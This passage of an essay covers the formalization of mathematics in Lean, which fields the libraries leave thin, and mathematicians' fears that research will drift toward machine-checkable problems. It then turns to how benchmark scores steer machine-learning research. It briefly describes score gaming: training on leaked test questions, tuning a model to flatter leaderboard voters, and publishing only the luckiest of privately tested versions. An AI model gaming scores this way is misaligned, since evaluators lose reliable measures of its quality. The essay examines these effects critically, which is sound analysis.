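theorem remainders (n : ℕ) (h : 1 ≤ n) :
    ∑ k ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, k ^ 2 % n ≤ (n ^ 2 - 1) / 2
```

Here `Finset.Icc 1 n` means the whole numbers from 1 to n, and `%` gives a remainder. The rest is school arithmetic. Lean builds the natural numbers from zero and a "next number" operation. Addition repeats that operation, multiplication repeats addition, and powers repeat multiplication. Lean's odd conventions cause no problems here. Division of natural numbers rounds down, as the conjecture requires. Subtraction stops at zero, which doesn't matter because n² is at least 1.

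The Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in algebraic geometry, needs a much longer chain. It concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations in complex numbers. Mathematicians describe the holes in such a shape with algebraic objects called cohomology classes. Some of these classes come from smaller polynomial shapes inside the larger one, and the conjecture says that combinations of them give every class of a certain kind, the Hodge classes. To state this in Lean, someone needs definitions of:

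1. complex projective space, and the smooth shapes that polynomial equations cut out of it
2. the same shapes as curved spaces on which calculus works
3. the cohomology of those spaces, which itself takes several layers of algebra and topology
4. the Hodge classes within that cohomology
5. the cycle class map, which assigns a cohomology class to each smaller polynomial shape

Some of these definitions also require proofs. For instance, whoever defines the cycle class map has to show that the smaller shapes have a class even when they have corners or cross themselves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean, describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture. Just stating the conjecture this way takes more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which lacks the cycle class map among other things.

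A deep result can be short to state. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's 199-page result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function takes only nine lines to state in Lean, because Mathlib already defines the function. The series 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ... converges only when the real part of s is above 1, so it isn't enough by itself to state where the zeros are. Mathlib's contributors had already extended the function to the rest of the plane.

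The first person to formalize a result in a poorly covered field also has to write the missing definitions, which everyone else can then reuse. Suppose the definitions take 10,000 lines and each result takes another 2,000. The first result then requires 12,000 lines and each later one 2,000, as every result would in a well-covered field. A mathematician who wants just one theorem checked has good reason to wait for someone else to write the definitions, but if everyone waits, the gap remains.

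### Missing definitions also make errors harder to find

Even a short theorem can be formalized incorrectly. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The Lean version is false because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Anyone who knows Lean can spot this error quickly, because every object in the statement is familiar.

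Checking a formal statement is much harder when its definitions are new. In November 2026 the startup Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof fills tens of thousands of pages. The Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. Reading them carefully at 100 lines an hour would take about 56 hours. The Xena project had not yet come across anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit none of the list's regular families.

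According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence against some errors. If a faulty definition had left a simple group off the list, the theorem would have been false, and Lean would have accepted no proof. But if the theorem says only that every finite simple group appears on the list, a mistaken extra entry would not prevent a proof.

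Open conjectures don't have even this protection, because they have no proof to help catch a mistake in the definitions. Formalizing the Hodge conjecture requires more trust in unreviewed definitions than formalizing the conjecture about remainders. AI can write the definitions, but people still have to check that they mean what mathematicians intended. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers formalized by AI, includes a warning to that effect.

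### Which fields are thin

On 24 September 2026, Mathlib contained 137,019 definitions and 289,120 theorems from 772 contributors (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026, *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*). *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) says it covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a good part of graduate mathematics and selected research topics. The counts of definitions and theorems don't show how the definitions are spread across fields.

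The subject tags in Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of Lean statements, give an indirect measure. The table shows some of the counts in the *Formal Conjectures Documentation*.

| Subject | Tagged statements |
|---|---|
| Number theory | 1,589 |
| Combinatorics | 992 |
| Quantum theory | 180 |
| Algebraic geometry | 85 |
| Group theory | 40 |
| Computer science | 24 |
| Manifolds and cell complexes | 14 |
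| Partial differential equations | 9 |
| Functional analysis | 8 |
| Category theory | 1 |
| Differential geometry | 1 |

Number theory and combinatorics account for about two-thirds of the tags. Algebraic topology, a major field, doesn't appear in the documentation's list. The counts include solved problems, textbook exercises and tests as well as open conjectures. A statement can have several tags, so the counts don't add up to the number of problems.

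Missing definitions explain only part of this imbalance. Mathlib has a lot of category theory, but the collection has only one statement about it. Number theory and combinatorics have many short, self-contained conjectures, and volunteers could take hundreds of them from ready-made sources such as the Erdős Problems website. Google DeepMind's *Ways to contribute* explains that contributors may write their own definitions, so a conjecture that Mathlib lacks the definitions for takes more work to add but isn't excluded.

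Volunteers' interests probably matter most for partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat or fluid speed change in space and time. Many of the basic equations can be stated with only functions, derivatives and integrals, all of which Mathlib has. OpenAI released a Lean formalization with its solution to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force. The low count for this field is therefore weak evidence that its problems are hard to state.

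Some mathematical concepts are hard to define. A differential equation can have several kinds of solution, including "weak" ones that are not smooth enough to differentiate in the usual way. A library has to support these kinds and the relations between them. Arithmetic has had settled definitions for much longer.

The style of proof also affects how much work formalization takes, even in fields where the statements are easy to formalize. Analysts often write C for a constant whose value may change from one line to the next, and readers understand that only its existence matters. In Lean, someone has to show that a suitable constant exists at each step. A topologist can sometimes convince colleagues with a drawing of one surface bending into another, but a Lean proof requires an explicit function.

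### Which of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code

According to Xena, about 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October came with some Lean code. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reports that about a third of the results have formal proofs. The figures may differ because one counts papers and the other counts results. The total could also have changed, since OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formalizations as they became available.

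A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main claim. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and estimates that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this. The mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a problem in topology and higher category theory, also leaves out the main result.

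If library gaps determined which results OpenAI could formalize, a larger share of its results should have complete Lean proofs in number theory than in topology or algebraic geometry. The zeta result and the two papers whose code omits the main theorem fit this prediction. But the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, also has Lean code, even though computer science has only 24 tagged statements in Formal Conjectures. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern. According to Xena, OpenAI also seems to have released the papers before finishing some of the formalizations, so timing may explain the omissions.

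The totals don't show which fields have the most Lean code, but someone could count it from the repository. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) already sorts 103 of the release's groups of papers by subject, mainly in computer science, combinatorics and logic, and marks those with a formalization. A fair comparison would also have to account for proof length, because a field with longer papers would have less Lean code even if Mathlib covered it perfectly.

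### Does coverage change what people study?

There is only anecdotal evidence that library coverage changes what mathematicians work on. The clearest examples come from people who build benchmarks. OEIS Open, for instance, uses integer sequences partly because their statements avoid long chains of definitions. These examples don't show whether a mathematician would give up a research topic for the same reason.

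Taylor's account of a community that studies Banach lattices suggests that a gap in a library can also lead people to fill it. Banach lattices are spaces whose elements have both a size and an order, as many spaces of functions do. In 2025 David Muñoz-Lahoz, a member of the community, formalized a fundamental theorem of the subject for fun. After learning in 2026 that AI could write Lean code, Muñoz-Lahoz started a library for the whole field. Within two months it contained the core theory. More than a dozen members have since verified their papers in Lean.

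These mathematicians did not move to a field that Mathlib covered better. Taylor reports generally choosing collaborators rather than problems. But Taylor is an enthusiast with access to the best AI models, and this case doesn't show how many other people chose a different topic because of the effort of formalizing their work. Formalization did affect how Taylor works. A long paper on differential equations may have five or six largely separate parts, and a mistake in one can ruin the whole paper. Checking each part in Lean lets the authors take bigger risks with the others.

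What mathematicians value can also shape what the library contains. Krippendorf and colleagues point to Buzzard's project to formalize a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has guided the development of much of the mathematics the proof needs. A library built around such targets would be uneven, but its most developed areas would be ones that at least some mathematicians consider important.

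Until recently, formalizing a research paper took so long that most mathematicians had no reason to consider it when they chose a problem. Mathlib's coverage therefore probably had little effect on their choices, and data from those years are a poor guide to what will happen now. The effect on AI systems may be larger. A system can check each step of its reasoning in Lean only if the definitions it needs have been formalized. If companies prefer problems on which their models can check their own work, gaps in Mathlib could affect which problems AI systems work on, even if human mathematicians ignored those gaps.

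Thesis topics and grant proposals could provide better evidence. Researchers could compare how these changed in one field after a volunteer's favorite definition entered Mathlib with how they changed over the same period in a similar field that gained no new definitions.

### When the definitions are about the physical world

Physicists have started Physlib, a library meant to do for physics what Mathlib does for mathematics, but it is far from complete. In a February 2026 discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), one user considered what it would take to formalize a new result in particle physics. The proof used time-ordered perturbation theory, a method for calculating how particles interact, and someone would first have had to develop that theory in Lean.

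Even with a complete library, Lean would accept any valid theorem about a physics formula without checking whether the formula is physically accurate. Krippendorf and colleagues illustrate this with a Lean definition of a particle that has a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive. They define its kinetic energy by the usual formula, ½mv², and prove that the energy is never negative. The proof is correct, but the formula works only for particles that move much more slowly than light. At 80% of the speed of light, it gives 0.32mc², where c is the speed of light, which is less than half the true value of about 0.67mc².

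A mathematician who suspects a misformalization can compare the Lean statement with the original theorem. A physicist also has to ask whether the written theory describes the physical system, which may take an experiment. Krippendorf and colleagues therefore separate three questions: whether the proof establishes the formal statement (the only one a proof assistant can check), whether that statement expresses the intended physical argument, and whether the assumptions suit the system.

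Even so, answering that question is useful in physics. Formalization revealed that a widely cited 2006 paper had missed edge cases in a condition for the stability of a model with extra Higgs particles. Spelling out every assumption can also make a doubtful one easier to notice. But when derivations become easier to check and their assumptions do not, physicists may be tempted to spend more time on derivations. This would be drift within a project, as when astronomers give more attention to an automated telescope's choice of targets than to interpreting its data.

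### How quickly AI can fill the gaps

One reply is that AI will soon fill these gaps. In May 2026, Meta claimed to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine reports that the work was full of errors. By September, Anthropic's agents had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts concluded that the formalization worked. In November, Anthropic said that the same job now took 30 hours.

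Axiom's announcements that month included formal proofs of the Weil conjectures, major results in algebraic geometry, and a formalization of the Stacks Project, a huge online textbook on the subject. Independent experts told Quanta Magazine they were satisfied with the work. These projects are good evidence against a permanent pull toward simple objects, since the companies chose them for their fame or importance and not because Mathlib made them easy to formalize.

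A formalization can be adequate for one paper without giving others a library to build on. For example, a definition of continuity that covers only functions of one real number is enough for a paper about such functions, but the next author, who works with functions on the plane, has to start again. Mathlib has a single definition that covers both cases and many more. Its reviewers check contributions for generality, fit with the rest of the library and ease of maintenance. Krippendorf and colleagues judge that AI is still weaker at choosing definitions and designing libraries than at writing proofs.

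In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions, a project that a team of mathematicians had already begun. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that the team found the code more trouble to clean up than it was worth and threw it away. They also expect Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value, even though it is correct. Neither theorem was in serious doubt, so the main reason to formalize them was to give others something to build on.

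The sphere-packing team relied heavily on AI for its own version. The slow part is deciding which definitions a field should share and reviewing them, which still depends on a few experts. If AI produces code much faster than these experts can review it, a field can have plenty of formal proofs and still lack definitions that a newcomer can trust. The contributors to Tau Ceti are AI systems, but people write the roadmaps that set which mathematics they formalize, so those people have a large say in which fields become easy to check by machine next.

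## What mathematicians fear from machine-checked mathematics, and the replies

AI companies now do much of the work of formalizing mathematics, and many mathematicians fear that these companies will influence which questions the field pursues. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* stated this fear in June 2026. A working group of 16 people wrote it after a conference at Leiden University, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Gowers attended the conference but did not sign the declaration. His *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* puts the number of signatures at over 3,000.

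The group warns that mathematicians may come to prioritize questions "because of their amenability to automated mathematics" over questions that experts would judge more significant. This warning describes drift almost exactly. The group expects the pressure to come from technology companies' growing involvement in research, and from tight university budgets that push mathematicians into partnerships with those companies on unequal terms. Hiring committees and funders might also start to reward the use of AI for its own sake, and therefore work on the kinds of problems AI can address.

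The declaration also explains why mathematics attracts AI companies. A program can check formalized proofs without human oversight, so a company can generate vast numbers of problems, check the proofs its models produce, and use the results as feedback for training. Companies often assume that a model trained to prove theorems will reason better about other things, and they use mathematical results in their advertising. A company needs a huge number of problems that the model can sometimes solve for training, and a few that people have heard of for advertising. Neither aim gives it a particular reason to look for the most important problems, although the famous ones usually are important.

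### The Fields medalists' argument

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Three days later, as Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration of their own. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and the other 24 accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields. Their objection has three premises and a conclusion:

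1. Solving problems is a proxy for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign that somebody had found new insights.
2. AI can produce solutions without the understanding that used to come with them.
3. Companies solve problems as a benchmark, so they want many answers quickly and often announce them before anyone has explained the new ideas properly.
4. Therefore, mass production of true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

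In their declarations, the two groups complain about nearly opposite choices of problems. The Leiden group feared that significant questions would lose out to those that suit machines, whereas the medalists object to a race for famous problems, which experts have considered significant for decades. A company could make both choices, by training on millions of minor problems and advertising with a few major ones, but the medalists' complaint is not itself evidence that research is drifting toward what machines can verify.

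Tao (2026) argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that solving a hard problem used to bring other benefits. It tended to produce a new technique, a community that used it, students who learned it and eventually textbooks, so mathematicians could aim at one of these goals and make progress on the rest. He expects this connection to break, as Goodhart's law predicts, if mathematicians or their machines pursue solutions alone. Tao divides problem solving into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI and proof assistants mainly speed up the first two, so proofs may accumulate faster than mathematicians can explain and absorb them. The Erdős Problems website already has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for.

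A backlog of undigested proofs isn't harmful by itself. If mathematicians went on digesting as many results as before, they would lose nothing and have more to choose from. The argument is incomplete without a reason why the later stages would suffer.

### Technical debt

Programmers use "technical debt" for the extra work that hastily written code creates later. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026), a mathematician at MIT, describes AI solutions as often cryptic, badly motivated and full of needless calculation, even when they are correct and contain important ideas. Somebody has to work through these solutions before others can learn from them. That work is unpleasant, and mathematicians give less credit for it than for the original discovery.

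One of Cohn's examples, which involves no AI, is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Even if the proof is valid, as Cohn assumes for the sake of argument, other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully, and it has had less impact than such a result should. A Lean proof would settle whether the argument was correct, but it wouldn't necessarily make the ideas easier to learn.

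By contrast, Cohn tried for years to solve a problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved. He thinks everyone gained, himself included, because her solution opened up new lines of work. The formalization of Viazovska's sphere packing results is a real case of technical debt, since the team threw away the code that Math, Inc.'s AI had produced.

Whether a flood of proofs does harm depends partly on how long they take to sort. Suppose the mathematicians in a field have time to digest 100 results a year, and deciding whether to digest a result takes a tenth as long as digesting it. If 100 results arrive each year, sorting them leaves time to digest 90. If 300 arrive, it leaves time for 70, and if 1,000 arrive, it leaves no time at all. But the best 70 of 300 results may be worth more than the best 90 of 100, so a moderate flood could still help. Machine checking helps create the flood, but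 it can also save some of the sorting time, because Lean rejects invalid proofs.

### Problems first or concepts first

Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but denies that the first premise describes all mathematicians. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from people who mainly want to solve problems, and see concepts as a means to that end, to people who mainly want to understand concepts, and see problems as the means. He worries that a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, could take the letter to mean that their temperament is wrong. He discloses that OpenAI gives him free access to its best models but has never paid him.

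Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, also sees no consensus about the field's goals, but he argues that proving theorems can't be the goal, because a computer could start from the axioms and prove theorems forever. That rules out proving as many theorems as possible as a goal, but not answering particular questions. A mathematician who has wondered for 20 years whether a conjecture is true may be glad to find out, even from a proof that nobody can follow.

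The first premise therefore holds for many mathematicians but not all. A weaker version is enough to support the medalists' conclusion, since mathematics could still suffer if one of its main goals were neglected. Even problem solvers need concepts, unless AI solves all their problems.

### Building on proofs that few people understand

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replies to the second premise in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but considers understanding relative. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, is too long for any one person to absorb completely. In his view, formally verified machine proofs also add to the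 tools mathematicians can use.

The Riemann hypothesis is a good example in Nguyen's favor. Mathematicians have proved many results on the assumption that it is true. A proof of the hypothesis would remove that assumption from all of them at once, and a number theorist could then rely on them without understanding the proof.

But mathematicians also borrow methods from proofs, and to do that they have to understand the proofs. Sometimes the work that comes before a proof is harder than the proof itself. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem that was straightforward to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding a framework in which to express it.

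Using AI doesn't always mean getting proofs without understanding, either. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) reports using AI to understand mathematical ideas better. This is one person's experience, and an established mathematician may find it easier than a student to learn from AI.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich who wrote the second response, asks why AI should become extremely good at proving theorems but stay weak at concepts. Collas (2026) wrote in August, in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, that no system yet chose which definitions were worth making, but would not bet against one doing so. If AI learns to explain its proofs and develop good concepts, Cohn's complaint about messy solutions will be much weaker, but people may still not understand the results. Cohn and Litt both hold that people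 have to work through ideas for themselves, which takes time however good the explanation is.

Litt also advises against favoring theory-building just because AI is worse at it, since models improve faster than universities adapt. Such a shift would be the opposite of a drift toward what machines can verify, but people would still be choosing what to study based on what machines can do.

### The profession's own rewards

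Doğan's other objection is that mathematicians created the incentives they now complain about. Departments count papers and citations, and committees judge postdocs by their publication lists. He writes that it would be strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Isabelle Gallagher, head of the French Mathematical Society, largely concedes the point in *Slow Maths* (Gallagher, 2026), where she recalls that the profession made heroes of colleagues for their technical skill and how many papers they published in prestigious journals.

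This objection challenges the medalists' choice of target rather than their conclusion. If universities reward proofs and machines make them easy to produce, a flood of proofs becomes more likely. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, calls theorems and papers "mispriced" and compares the best career strategy under the present rewards to playing a slot machine. A mathematician can ask an AI agent to choose conjectures, resolve them and check the work, and can produce several short papers a day without learning anything. The agent would presumably choose conjectures it could resolve, so research would drift toward those questions even though no mathematician had preferred them.

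It is less clear what should replace the old proxy. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) suggests giving academic credit for explanations that show why an idea is natural to try. People would have to judge those explanations, because Lean can't.

### Deciding what is worth proving

Mark Braverman of Princeton thinks mathematicians should decide what they want to happen instead of asking what will happen to them. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that mathematicians used to value results largely for their difficulty. A result mattered if it overcame a notorious barrier or helped reach an established goal. Now that machines can overcome many of those barriers, mathematicians have to decide openly which questions deserve attention. AI can help them explore the options, but it can't decide what matters to people.

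Critics might accuse mathematicians of unfairly changing their standards. Braverman replies that changing them is part of the job. If someone invented alchemy and the price of gold collapsed the same day, nobody would blame appraisers for changing their valuations.

This freedom makes drift harder to detect. If mathematicians decide what is important, they can justify almost any shift toward checkable questions by later deciding that those questions are important. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues voice a similar fear that "means reshape ends", so that what a new technology can do will come to determine what counts as significant. Braverman wants mathematicians to revise their values deliberately. The change that Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues fear would be unintended, but the two could look the same from outside. A fair test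 for drift would use judgments of importance that experts recorded before they knew which problems AI could solve.

### Has AI changed which topics mathematicians choose?

The Leiden group presents its claim about topics as a risk and offers no data, but the claim is testable because papers record what mathematicians work on. Some of the best data so far come from Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*. They used a language model to search all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026 for disclosures of AI use. In 1,712 papers, authors disclosed a substantive use, such as constructing a proof, formalizing one or formulating a problem. The share of such papers rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August, and it varied greatly between fields.

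| Field | Papers | Substantive AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Metric geometry | 305 | 13.1% |
| Combinatorics | 3,382 | 11.7% |
| Number theory | 1,698 | 8.0% |
| Algebraic geometry | 1,462 | 6.5% |
| Category theory | 216 | 3.7% |
| Partial differential equations | 3,035 | 2.2% |
| Numerical analysis | 2,195 | 1.9% |

The Leiden group would expect the high rates in combinatorics and number theory, since these fields also dominate collections of formal statements. Other rows fit less well. Numerical analysis has one of the lowest rates, even though programs can test many of its methods for computing approximate answers. Algebraic geometry often needs long chains of definitions in Lean, but its rate is about three times that of partial differential equations. Some of the differences may also reflect how willing authors are to disclose their use of AI.

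More importantly, these rates show where mathematicians use AI, not whether they changed topics to use it. The growth of combinatorics is more suggestive of such a change. Nee and colleagues measured a 57.4% rise, so about 36% of this year's combinatorics papers are additional. But even if every combinatorics paper that disclosed substantive AI use were additional, they would account for only about a third of the growth. This estimate is rough because the two studies cover slightly different months. Undisclosed use could explain much of the rest.

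Authors reported using AI to construct proofs in 1,225 papers and to formulate problems in only 146. This could mean that mathematicians are neglecting questions in favor of proofs, or that they are leaving proofs to AI so that they can spend more time on questions.

There is better evidence that AI users converge on the same problems. Litt reports that three groups produced very similar proofs of Feige's 1/e conjecture almost simultaneously, and that two of them disclosed that AI had found the result. Jin and colleagues' data include problems that authors reported fully solving with substantive use of AI. Of the 50 oldest, 14 are connected to Erdős. Convenient lists of problems may therefore guide attention, as the Erdős Problems website already seemed to do. But OpenAI's 372 results cover most broad areas of mathematics, so any pull toward checkable topics has not confined AI to a few fields.

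A stronger test would start with problems that experts ranked by significance before 2025. If mathematicians had since moved toward the checkable problems and away from equally ranked ones that no program could check, the Leiden group's fear would have solid support.

### Credit, jobs and training

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, objects that many public statements confuse fears about jobs with the aim of research. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he admits he shares those fears but argues against preserving unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working. The loss of jobs is a separate problem from the choice of worse topics, and choosing better topics would not solve it.

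Direct evidence supports the complaint about credit. The Leiden group says that models often fail to cite the work they draw on, and First Proof's referees found the same fault in AI solutions. Nguyen replies that technology has often made prized skills obsolete, such as finding longitude at sea. That may be a good answer to someone who wants to keep winning prizes, but it doesn't address the complaint of someone whose work a model used without citation. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), Gowers questions strict rules that reserve credit for humans but also warns that expertise could erode.

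Both sides mostly offer forecasts about jobs. Braverman points out that academic research mathematics in the United States employs only about 8,000 people, so ending it would save society little. This is a reason to keep paying mathematicians, but it doesn't show that universities will keep paying them.

Training matters most to the medalists' argument, because they value problems partly for what students learn by attempting them. Litt offers two early signs of trouble. People are posting fewer questions and answers on MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians help one another, and several colleagues have told him they no longer discuss unfinished work because a model could complete it from a few key ideas. Neither sign measures what students learn, and MathOverflow was already losing users to other forums.

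An experience from Gowers's childhood supports the medalists on this point. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by taking differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences of those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next are 6 and 6. He found that taking differences n times turns the nth powers into the constant n!, which is 6 for cubes, and he later understood the topic better for having discovered this himself. Euler had already proved the case Gowers was attempting, more than 200 years earlier, so a problem doesn't have to be unsolved to teach someone mathematics. But doctoral students usually have to prove something new, which becomes harder if AI solves suitable problems first.

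## How benchmark scores steer machine learning research

The Fields medalists object that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark. Machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, has relied on benchmarks for decades, so it offers a longer record of how a shared score affects researchers' choices.

### How a shared test organizes a field

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) divides a benchmark into a problem, a dataset split between training and testing, a scoring method, and a public ranking called a leaderboard. In the MNIST benchmark, for example, programs learn to recognize handwritten digits using one set of images, and their score is the share of new images they identify correctly.

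In interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language researchers remembered a small community where everybody knew everybody. The US defense research agency DARPA funded their work without asking for specific results, and they impressed one another with demonstrations of things no machine had done before. Benchmarks spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as the field became too big for people to follow through their friends. According to *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), government agencies had introduced benchmarking after the AI slump of the 1980s to find out what their grants were producing.

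A score also saves reviewers work. They can judge a claim of 91% on a test where the previous best was 89% by looking at a table, whereas to judge a new theory of why neural networks learn, they have to follow the argument and think of objections. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) warn in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that reviewers short of time often give too much weight to such easily checked signals.

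Work without a good score is harder to publish. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, complains that reviewers can reject an idea because it lacks large benchmark results, and that they tend to mistake size and complexity for depth. An unfamiliar method is also at a disadvantage because its rivals have had years of tuning, and its inventor must repeat much of that work to get a comparable score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson's conclusion that a scientist who needs a record score is safest making a small improvement to a proven method. These claims are plausible, but none of these papers measures how many good ideas reviewers have rejected.

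### Four ways a score goes wrong

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that Goodhart's law covers, and the table illustrates them with examples from machine learning.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest score also picks lucky errors | A team trains 20 versions of a model and publishes the top scorer, which was partly lucky |
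| Extremal | The score tracks quality in the usual range but not beyond it | Models answer nearly everything correctly, and the remaining differences come from mistakes in the answer key |
| Causal | Someone raises the score in a way that doesn't improve quality | A team trains its model on leaked test questions |
| Adversarial | People with other goals exploit the score | A company that mainly wants first place tunes its model to flatter the voters |

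The regressional effect needs no dishonesty. Suppose that score = merit + noise, where merit and noise are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An entry scores 3. Since merit and noise have the same distribution, they contribute equally on average, so the entry's expected merit is only 1.5. More generally, if merit has variance V and noise has variance N,

expected merit = score × V / (V + N)

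With less noise, say N = 0.25, the same entry has an expected merit of 2.4. With N = 3, it is 0.75.

The top scorer is still the best choice, because an entry that scores 3 has an expected merit of 1.5, while one that scores 2 has an expected merit of 1. But there is a 31% chance that the entry with 2 is really better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, since probability theory supplies the correction, which here is to halve every score. Readers can then estimate how good the winner is, but the ranking doesn't change, so researchers competing for first place have just as much reason to try for a lucky score.

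The problem gets worse if the score is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how common such large errors are. Suppose one entry in a thousand triggers a bug that adds 10 points. An entry that scores 3 almost certainly didn't trigger it, so its expected merit is still 1.5. An entry that scores 10 almost certainly did, so its expected merit is 0, the same as an average entry's. If someone compares five entries, probably none of them will have triggered the bug, but a program that searches through a million will find about a thousand that did. This is one danger of training models on automatic rewards.

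### Secret tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and a statistical method turns the votes into scores. Because people do the judging, Arena isn't a verifier, but reading its ranking takes no effort or expertise.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. According to the paper's NeurIPS abstract, the model Meta made public entered the ranking in second place.

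To see how much luck matters, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the gap is ordinary noise, because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. The gap is noise, but a company that publishes only its best result benefits from that noise. If these are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above the model's true score.

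The two sides disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues estimate from simulations that testing 10 or 20 versions adds 50 to 100 points. LMArena replies that this result depends on how much the researchers assumed scores would vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new users vote. LMArena also argues that private tests help companies find their best model, so the improvement is real and not just luck. The advantage from luck alone is therefore probably modest and temporary, though the ranking may get the most attention in the first days after a launch. LMArena says any provider may test several versions, but Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory that had done so.

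Training for the test may matter more. The researchers trained one model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions similar to the leaderboard's. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons when trained with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. The Arena data did little to improve its performance on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, whereas the real leaderboard uses people's votes.

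Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with the leaderboard's. But a correlation among ordinary models may break down once someone trains a model specifically for one of the two tests, as the causal form of Goodhart's law predicts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a team can raise a score without making its model much better in general, but weaker evidence about how far the model could climb on the real leaderboard.

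Arena still lets providers test several versions in private under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. But if it collected votes before a model's release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also publishes a list of the models it has retired.

### Does the test measure what it names?

Even without luck or cheating, a score can measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its name suggests. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks selected from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

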